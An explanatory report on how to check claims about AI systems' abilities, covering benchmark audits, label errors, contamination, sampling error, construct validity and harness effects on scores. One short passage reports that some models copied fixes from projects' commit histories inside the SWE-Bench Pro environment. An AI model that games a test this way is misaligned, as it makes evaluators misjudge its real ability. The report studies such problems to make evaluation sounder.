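# Verifying capability and transparency claims for general-purpose AI systems

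## What a claim about an AI system says, and what it takes to check it

A general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI model and its surrounding software that people can use for many tasks without the developer preparing it for each one. Developers and commentators often claim that a system can pass a medical exam, has proved a theorem by itself, or lets users see how it reasons. Companies use such claims to decide what to buy, and governments use them when writing rules. Knowing the parts of a system helps in checking claims about it.

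The central part of an AI system is the model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training. During training, software runs the model over a huge body of data (text, code, images, graded attempts at tasks) and adjusts the parameters slightly each time the output misses its target. The model's skills develop through this process and are not written in by engineers, so even the developer has to run tests to learn which skills the model has.

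A language model on its own takes in text and assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next. A harness is the software that connects the model to a task. It supplies instructions, memory, and tools such as web search or a place to run code, and it sets limits on time and spending.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark might have 500 mathematics questions, with the score being the share that a system answers correctly. People usually want to know about something broader, such as mathematical reasoning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies, calls this the measurement construct, an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly. Researchers have to infer the ability from the score they observe.

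### Three kinds of claim

A capability claim has the form "it can do X". Capability means what a system can do under some reachable conditions, rather than what it did on one occasion. An autonomy claim has the form "it did X without human help". It is about how a particular event happened, including who chose the problem, threw away the bad drafts, and fixed the final one.

People often confuse a system's autonomy with the quality of its work. An expert can guide a mediocre system to a good result, and a system can produce poor work without any help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) grades scientific systems on six levels of autonomy. At level 0, the AI performs only the calculations or searches that someone explicitly requests; at level 5, it finds important problems and runs whole research programmes with no human intervention. The scale does not measure intelligence or scientific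 merit. The evidence for a system's level can also be weak. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, uses a special mark for systems whose level is based only on their authors' claims and has not been checked independently.

Transparency claims concern what people can know about a system. "Transparency" can refer to at least three things: published documents, such as a developer's account of its training data and tests; a model's explanation of its own answer; or the internal computation that produced the answer. A developer can do well on one and badly on another. For instance, releasing a model's parameters lets anyone download and inspect every number in the model, but doesn't explain what the numbers do. So "this system is transparent" means little until someone specifies which kind of transparency they mean.

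### The six parts of a checkable claim

The claim "this model can do research mathematics" is too vague to test as worded. In the essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes the general claim as a template in which some AI tools, at some expense and with some supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, at some rate of success and some level of quality. Each "some" is a blank, and two people who fill in the blanks differently can disagree about the claim even when they agree on the facts.

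A checkable claim about an AI system's capability specifies six things: the exact system, the harness, the range of tasks, the budget and number of tries, the standard of success, and the human help given. The First Proof project shows what it takes to establish these details. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, February 2026) opened the project with ten questions from the authors' own research, whose answers were encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and nobody verified how much the humans had helped. For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran every test themselves.

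*The exact system.* The test covered four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three from academic teams, all built on models that were publicly available on 28 May 2026. A brand name alone would have been too vague because versions change, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

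The academic entries were harnesses that called public models. Some did better at mathematics than the underlying models alone, at substantial cost. The model and the harness produced those results together, so a claim that attributes them to "this model" is inaccurate.

The experiment used ten problems, ranging from computability theory to von Neumann algebras. Each had come up in a mathematician's work and had a known, unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The organisers had tried candidate problems on several other models, with a 30-minute limit, and those models had solved none of the ten. All ten asked for a proof. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but have no concrete proposal for testing it, so the experiment left out a large part of research mathematics.

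*The budget and number of tries.* Each system got one attempt, with 24 hours for the whole set and no cap on the amount of text it could generate. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. If a system succeeds on a tenth of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in twenty is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Reporting only the best of twenty attempts would therefore make the system look much more reliable than it is.

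Two or three expert referees read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. A solution passed if they judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

No human helped once a run began, and the organisers could vouch for that because they controlled the cloud machines used for the runs.

Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system. The vague sentence can therefore be replaced with a more specific one: between 28 May and 1 June 2026, four named systems could between them prove seven of ten unpublished research-level statements with short known proofs, in one attempt, within a day, unaided, to a standard that expert referees would pass. This version is more useful because it could have turned out false. It also keeps the reader from over-reading the result. Seven is a pooled count, so no single system solved more than seven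 problems, and some may have solved far fewer. The date matters because, according to Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science by August.

Few published scores come with this much detail. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric from public sources. They found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum output length or the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Some of the missing values may be in documents that the database didn't capture, but a reader who sees a bare score should still expect most of the six parts to be missing. NIST, the US standards agency, reached a similar judgement in January 2026,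 writing in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

To claim that a system can do X is to claim that it does X under some reachable conditions. One success in a sound test proves the claim, but a failure proves much less, because the system may still do X under other conditions.

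*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from cognitive science the distinction between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (how that capacity shows under given conditions). A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. A language model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the relevant competence. In First Proof, one of the four systems returned no solution to the sixth problem because of a technical fault, which a careless scorer would have recorded as a weakness in lattice theory.

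A system can produce the right answer without having the ability in question. The answer may have been in its training data (researchers call this contamination), or the system may have used a shortcut that happens to work on the questions asked, or been right by chance. One way to check is to vary the question. Suppose a system gives the correct area of a field 7 metres by 9. Its answer should change if the 9 becomes an 8, but not if the field becomes a carpet. A system that fails either check probably wasn't multiplying.

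People can still disagree about which ability a correct and fresh proof shows. Three systems solved the second First Proof problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question. Several of the solutions borrowed his phrasing, in places line by line, and never cited him. These solutions are evidence that the systems can adapt a known argument to a similar problem, but weaker evidence that they can find a new one. One system's solution to the fifth problem is better evidence of that second ability, because it took a novel route that impressed the referees.

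*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes three claims that people tend to confuse: that a capability is absent from a model, partially present, or robustly present. It uses the notation *f*|ₐ ≈ *g* to mean "model *f* has capability *g* over domain *A*". To show that a capability is partially present, a tester needs only a small domain where the model succeeds. A claim of generality, that the capability is robustly present, covers everything in a large domain, so a fair failure inside that domain counts against it and no finite list of successes can prove it.

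Successes can still put a limit on the failure rate if the tester draws the tasks at random from the domain. A system that fails a share *p* of the time will pass *n* such tasks in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with a perfect score at the usual 95% confidence level. A system that passes ten out of ten tasks could plausibly fail about 26% of the time, and one that passes a hundred out of a hundred about 3%. Drawing tasks at random is harder than running many of them. Nobody has a list of all research mathematics to draw from, and the First Proof organisers chose their ten problems for balance across fields and difficulty, after screening out easy ones, so the score of seven out of ten applies only to those problems.

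The claim that a system cannot do X is even harder to support. It requires evidence of a serious effort at elicitation, which means bringing out the model's best possible performance. For example, no system made substantial progress on the fourth problem, in metric geometry. This result shows only that four systems failed in one attempt each in the spring of 2026.

### Why checking is hard

Unlike the maker of a pocket calculator, the developer of a general-purpose AI system cannot list everything the product can do, because users keep inventing new tasks and any test covers only a small fraction of them.

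The output also doesn't show how it was produced. A correct paragraph looks the same whether the system worked it out by reasoning, recalled the text from training, or had help from a person.

The developer holds the training data, the logs and the record of failed runs, and also sells the product. Tao describes the result in mathematics, where companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the human scaffolding or the computing bill. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see a structural conflict of interest, including pressure on a company's safety staff to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a product ships on time. Outsiders may be free of that conflict, but they usually lack access to the evidence.

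Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-and-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Of the 181 cases they found where more than one organisation had reported on the same measure, 51.9% had scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Differences in set-up, rather than cheating, could explain much of this, but a reader who saw only one score would not know that another organisation had reported a different one.

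Independence is also a matter of degree. First Proof accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI but barred its problem-setters from taking work from AI companies during the project. Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety effort and now runs an AI company, objects to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body funded by the leading developers. Taylor thinks this would place the measurement inside the institutions being measured.

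How hard a claim is to check depends on the field. Taylor points out that anyone can download a machine-checkable proof and verify it in minutes, whereas engineering and biotechnology have nothing comparable. Even in mathematics, the check covers only the proof, not how many attempts came before it or how much a person helped.

### Verification, evaluation and audit

The effort to make developers' claims checkable goes back to a workshop in April 2019 and the report that came out of it a year later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. In it, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) complained that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess with the information that developers publish. They defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments, a deliberately looser standard than mathematical proof. Their list of typical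 claims includes "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", and it is hard to imagine what would refute that. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" is much easier to verify, provided the protocols exist and somebody can see the records.

The 2020 report borrowed a method from safety engineering that divides a case into the claim, the evidence, and the argument connecting them. People often skip the argument. Suppose the claim is that a system proved a theorem unaided, and the evidence is a log of the run. The log supports the claim only if it is complete, so the argument has to give a reason to believe that it is. One reason could be that an outside party controlled the machine. The report also sorted the ways of producing evidence into three kinds: institutional, such as outside audits and rewards for finding flaws; software, such as audit trails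 and interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations); and hardware, such as secure chips and precise measurement of computing power. It dealt mainly with safety, security, fairness and privacy, but claims about ability need to be just as precise.

The 2026 auditing paper, which has the same lead author, Miles Brundage, defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, for example a figure for the computing power used in training. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Running a benchmark is evaluation, and confirming that a company's published score came from the model it sells is verification. The term "assessment" covers either or both.

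An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the relevant standards, or both. Brundage and colleagues want third parties to audit the most advanced developers, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Each audit would be at one of four assurance levels, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust.

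## Test scores and the quality of the test data

To produce a benchmark score, someone has to collect the tasks, decide what counts as a correct answer, and write a rule or program to mark each attempt. A mistake in any of these steps changes the score even though the system is the same.

One widely used test of programming ability, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from problems reported on GitHub, a code-sharing website, in 12 open-source Python projects. A human programmer has already fixed each problem. The model receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. The testing software then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

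Other benchmarks mark answers differently. In FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model submits a short piece of Python code that returns its answer and scores one point if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. In Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems, a second language model, called the judge, checks whether the model's answer matches the reference answer.

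The data behind a score can mislead in three ways. The marking may be wrong or unfair, so that a good answer counts as a failure or a bad one as a success. Contamination may have given the model the answers in advance. Or the tasks may be a poor sample of the ability the benchmark is named after.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench had many unfair tasks, and in 2024 OpenAI paid for a clean-up. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported SWE-bench Verified scores in most major model releases. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the test.

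OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes the audit that followed. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or human.

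The tests were too narrow in 49 of the tasks (35.5%), meaning they required a detail that was not in the task description. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool use Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose. A correct solution that uses any other name crashes before the tests check what it does.

In another 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests checked for features that the description left out. One comes from sympy, a mathematics library, where a programmer had fixed three separate problems with a function for finding roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covers only one of these problems, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The last 7 tasks had other faults.

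Eighty-two tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already within three points of that.

The 84% ceiling is approximate, though. The auditors looked only at tasks that o3 struggled with, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark, and the other 362 tasks may also be faulty. An audit of failures is poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong solutions. A model could also score above the ceiling by guessing an unstated function name.

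### Memorised answers

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI does not say whether all 31 are among the 82. If they are, the ceiling rises to 449 of the 500 tasks, or about 90%.

Memory explains these successes better than guessing does, though guessing could explain a few. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter had appeared "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django's public release notes list it under version 4.1. Even a skilled programmer who had never read those notes would have had no reason to pick that name.

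OpenAI then tested for contamination across the whole benchmark. It gave GPT-5 each task's number, description, tests and human-written fix, and told it to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to find out how much of this information they had already learned. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new task-specific detail each reply contained, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions.

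All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Gemini, given only a task number, produced details of the description and the fix word for word. Claude quoted a comment from the original programmer's code. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact fix from a fragment of one sentence.

Recall of this kind is strong evidence that a model saw the task in training. It is weaker evidence that the score is inflated, because a model that can recite a fix under persistent questioning might also have been able to solve the task without recalling it. OpenAI reports that exposure makes success more likely, but does not estimate how many points it adds. If a probe finds no recall, the model may still have seen the task, since a better question might have revealed it.

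Another method comes closer to measuring the size of the effect. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan sorted the problems in two older coding benchmarks by their similarity to training data. Models did better on the most similar problems than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may arise because common problems tend to be easy. The method also requires access to the training data, which most leading developers keep private.

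Contamination is easier to prevent than to detect. Benchmark authors can put their files behind a password or add a canary string, unique text that lets developers find the files and filter them out of training data. They can also keep collecting new problems and record the date of each, so testers can use only those that appeared after a model's training ended. Unsolved problems have no answers to leak, but Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a benchmark of 68 open problems, that controlled testing doesn't remove contamination from related literature.

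### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory, but OpenAI withdrew the advice after five months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task in its original code, running tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all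 public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

These numbers are consistent only if models passed some broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 482 of the 731 tasks were sound, so a model that solved only those would score 66%. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, at least 105 of them on broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests lax enough to pass an incomplete fix, but the engineers listed this as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. The same calculation with the agents' lower count leaves at least 26.

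Models could have got those passes by guessing, remembering the answer or looking it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of changes to their code. This inflates the score in the same way as contamination, though it isn't strictly contamination because the answer was in the test environment and not in the training data.

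Developers know about the problem. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's SWE-Bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies reported the scores anyway. Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task in either audit. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate every model's score on the sound tasks alone.

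### Errors in mathematics and science tests

Experts write many of the hardest tests, but these tests can still contain errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and developed FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, then carried out a full human review. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that this review found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

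Nearly all FrontierMath problems are private, and only twelve are public. Keeping problems private protects the test against contamination, but it also means few outsiders can spot errors in the answer key.

Readers had reported errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a public collection of 2,500 expert-level questions from many fields. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all of the questions in *HLE-Verified*. Subject experts assessed each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house reviewers made the final decision. 668 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to those that looked repairable, and the reviewers chose between the corrections or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

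One of the wrong answers was to a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the target accepts if both are the same model. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny numerical differences between hardware operations. But the question was about the theoretical rate, which is exactly 100%.

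Many of the revised questions had errors only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score, so the last two columns below cover only the ones whose question or answer needed changing. All figures are percentages of text-only questions, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Faulty questions, original | Faulty questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
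| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Every model gained between 7 and 12 points on the whole exam, and their order stayed the same. On the faulty questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

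The repaired scores may be slightly too high. All seven models did better on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole, perhaps because experts could repair only the questions they could solve. The reviewers also used models' answers as supporting evidence, which could bias the corrections towards answers models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, though Qwen gained no more than its rivals.

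Even a correct reference answer is no use if the judge can't tell whether a response matches it. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, had a mathematician go through all of Omni-MATH twice. The judge could not mark 247 of the problems properly, for example because a figure was missing or the problem asked for a proof. One problem asked for the perimeter of a shape in a missing figure. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and the judge marked it wrong because the reference answer was 23.

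Ballon and colleagues then had both Omni-Judge, which came with the benchmark, and GPT-5 mini mark the same answers to the remaining 4,181 problems. The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Mathematicians examined 100 of these cases and, leaving aside 14 where the benchmark was at fault, found Omni-Judge wrong in 96.4%, usually because it had failed to recognize that two expressions were equal. Switching to GPT-5 mini as the judge also changed the ranking and put Gemini 3 Pro first.

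GPT-5 mini made mistakes for a different reason. Its instructions were to treat the answer on file as correct. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The answer on file lists four pairs but omits 9 and 2, which also work because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong.

Older benchmarks also have errors. MMLU is a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and developers have quoted scores on it for years. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran twelve models from three companies on 5,406 of the questions. Yue and Vance examined 69 questions where the models' shared answer conflicted with the official one, and found the official answer wrong in 63. The true number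 of errors is probably higher, because this method can't find a wrong official answer if the models give the same answer.

### How flawed questions change a score

A short formula shows what flawed questions do to a score. Let ρ be the share of flawed items in the test, *a* the system's accuracy on the sound items, and *g* the rate at which the marking counts its answers to flawed items as correct. The score *S* is then

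*S* = (1 − ρ)*a* + ρ*g*

A perfect programmer has *a* = 1 on SWE-bench Verified. With ρ = 0.164 and *g* = 0, the score is 0.836, which rounds to the same 84% ceiling.

Solving the formula for accuracy on the sound tasks gives *a* = (*S* − ρ*g*)/(1 − ρ). Suppose a model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified. If it passes none of the 82 flawed tasks, its accuracy on the sound ones is 0.80/0.836, or about 96%. If it passes 31 of the flawed tasks, *g* is 0.378 and its accuracy on the sound ones is 88%. A reader who doesn't know *g* can't tell from the published score which accuracy is correct.

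On Humanity's Last Exam, the repairs raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 38.04 points on the faulty questions and by 9.95 points overall, so the faulty questions must make up about 26% of the exam (9.95/38.04). The model originally scored 33.35% on the whole exam and 14.44% on the faulty questions (*g*). Its accuracy on the questions that Zhai and colleagues left alone (*a*) was therefore (33.35 − 0.26 × 14.44)/0.74, or about 40%, nearly seven points above its original score. Some of those questions are among the uncertain ones, so the 40% figure may still be affected by errors in the test data.

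For two systems, the difference in score is

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (1 − ρ)(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + ρ(*g*₁ − *g*₂)

If the flaws affect both systems equally, *g*₁ equals *g*₂ and the last term disappears. The better system stays ahead, with a slightly smaller lead. The order can reverse only if the weaker system does much better on the flawed items. On SWE-bench Verified, a system that is three percentage points worse on the sound tasks would have to pass about 13 more of the 82 flawed ones to overtake the better system. Memorised answers could easily make up that difference, since they help most on tasks that skill alone can't solve. Contamination can also raise *a* itself, and the formula doesn't correct for that.

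### Sampling error

Even a test with no flaws would give an uncertain score, because its tasks are a sample of those it could have included, and a different sample could have given a different score. If a system's true success rate is *p* and the test has *n* tasks drawn at random, the standard error of the score, which is its typical distance from *p*, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The score falls within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time.

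The hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems. Epoch AI has published two of them, so scores are normally based on the other 41, and each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points. For a system with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.8 points, so scores anywhere from about 35% to 65% would be unsurprising. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a system with a true rate of 80% would usually score within 3.5 points of it. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

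Running a model several times on the same questions, as Zhai and colleagues did, averages out the randomness in its output but not the effect of which questions happen to be in the test.

Comparing two systems on the same tasks is more precise than these margins suggest, because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. Suppose one system scores 75% and another 80% on the same 500 tasks. If they had been tested on separate sets of 500 tasks, the margin on the five-point difference would be about five points, and luck could explain it. But if the second system solved 35 tasks that the first failed, and failed only 10 that the first solved, the margin shrinks to less than three points and the lead is probably real. Checking this requires task-by-task results, which a headline score doesn't include.

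The standard error assumes that the tasks are a random sample, which benchmark developers can rarely draw. It doesn't measure whether the tasks they chose instead are good.

### Whether the test measures the ability it names

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can have perfect marking, no contamination and thousands of questions and still lack construct validity. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, lists problems with construct validity among the systemic flaws of AI benchmarks. It also criticises testing mostly text-based models, and testing each one only once, when people use AI systems over time and alongside other software.

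SWE-bench Verified, usually described as a test of software engineering, covers only part of that work. Its tasks all come from 12 Python projects, and each is to fix one reported problem. Software engineers also decide what to build, review each other's work and keep old systems running. OpenAI observes that the reports and fixes behind benchmarks like this one often came out of long exchanges between a project's contributors, and a model that sees only the first report can't join in. When a report is ambiguous, the model has to guess what it means, whereas a good engineer would ask.

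FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so a model that finds the right number by a lucky shortcut gets the same credit as one that could prove it. The First Proof experiment had expert referees read whole proofs, which is closer to what mathematicians do but takes much more work per problem.

Researchers can collect evidence for construct validity by, for example, asking practitioners whether the tasks cover the job, or checking whether the score changes with something irrelevant, such as the format of the answer. The most useful evidence for a buyer is whether models that score well also do well at the real work. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. Even if the 70% is accurate, it measures how well the model fixes reported bugs in well-known Python projects, which may be nothing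 like the director's own code.

Some newer tests are based on real work. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals in each field write tasks privately and had trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. This addresses both contamination and narrow marking, but it is slow and expensive.

### What flawed data can still support

When a test set contains wrong labels, the ranking of models is more reliable than their scores. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) reported wrong labels in ten standard machine-learning test sets, with an average error rate of at least 3.3%. ImageNet, the dominant picture-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, had 2,916 errors, about 6% of its test images. The paper found that correcting or removing the ImageNet errors did not change the ranking of models. But on corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if originally mislabelled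 images became just 6% more common in the test.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes that models' accuracies don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but the ranking of models does. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that was as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

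*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that when labels are costly and sometimes wrong, a tester who only wants to know which of two models is more accurate should buy one label for each of many items rather than several for each of a few. The proof covers models that sort things into two classes. It doesn't help a tester who needs to know how good each model is.

Hardt is much less confident about rankings of language models. The ImageNet models all trained on the same data, but today's language models train on different, mostly undisclosed collections of web text, so one may rank higher only because its training data prepared it better for the test. Rankings also often combine scores from many tasks, and adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

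Broken tasks are less likely to account for all of a very large change in score. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. By the engineers' count, broken tasks could account for at most 34 of those points, even if models had gone from failing all of them to passing all of them. At least 23 points, or about 167 tasks, must have come from tasks that the engineers didn't find broken. Memorised or copied solutions could account for some of those too, so the rise is good evidence that models improved, but not of how much.

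Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarizes Hardt's view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". One fix he suggests is to train every model briefly on the same task-specific data before the test. This should reduce the advantage of a model that had already seen similar material. However, for many commercial systems, only the developer can do this additional training.

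Other fixes only require publishing more information. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with a record of what its auditors found, which unstated requirements its tests enforce, and how models score on the cleaner part of the benchmark. In October 2026, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had begun publishing reviews of other organisations' benchmarks.

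## How test conditions change the score

A model can get very different scores on the same test depending on how the tester runs it, even if the test has correct answers, fresh questions and a large sample. Researchers can measure this effect by keeping the model and the tasks the same and changing the conditions, such as the harness or the number of tries. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recently scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

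### The ARC-AGI-3 games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, built 135 games for ARC-AGI-3 and keeps 110 of them private. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, describes their design. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and the game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The easy first level introduces the basic controls, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught.

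The score depends on how many actions the AI system needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap slightly above the human standard. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. Reasoning of any length doesn't count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, so the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the score.

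To set the human baseline, ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play its games at a testing centre in San Francisco. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 90-minute sessions, for which people received about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt at a game and had never seen it before. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Until April 2026, ARC Prize used the second-best player's number, which gave too much weight to lucky guesses.

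A typical person may not be able to solve the whole benchmark, even though ARC Prize describes it as 100% solvable by humans. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Each level's baseline excludes people who got stuck on it, so matching the baseline throughout means playing as efficiently as the median successful player on every level of every game. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

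When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%.

### Two memory settings

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled its developers because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games in ARC Prize's harness. OpenAI then built its own harness with two memory settings turned on, and the model scored 38.3% while producing about a sixth as much text.

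The reason is that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each turn. On each turn, the harness sent the model the current grid and a record of earlier turns. The model reasoned before naming an action, and might work out, for example, that a blue block moves only when a red one is next to it. The harness kept only the action and a brief note, so on the next turn the model could see what it had done but not the reasoning behind it. It had to work out the rules again from the list of moves, and if it was halfway through a ten-move plan, it had to reconstruct the plan too.

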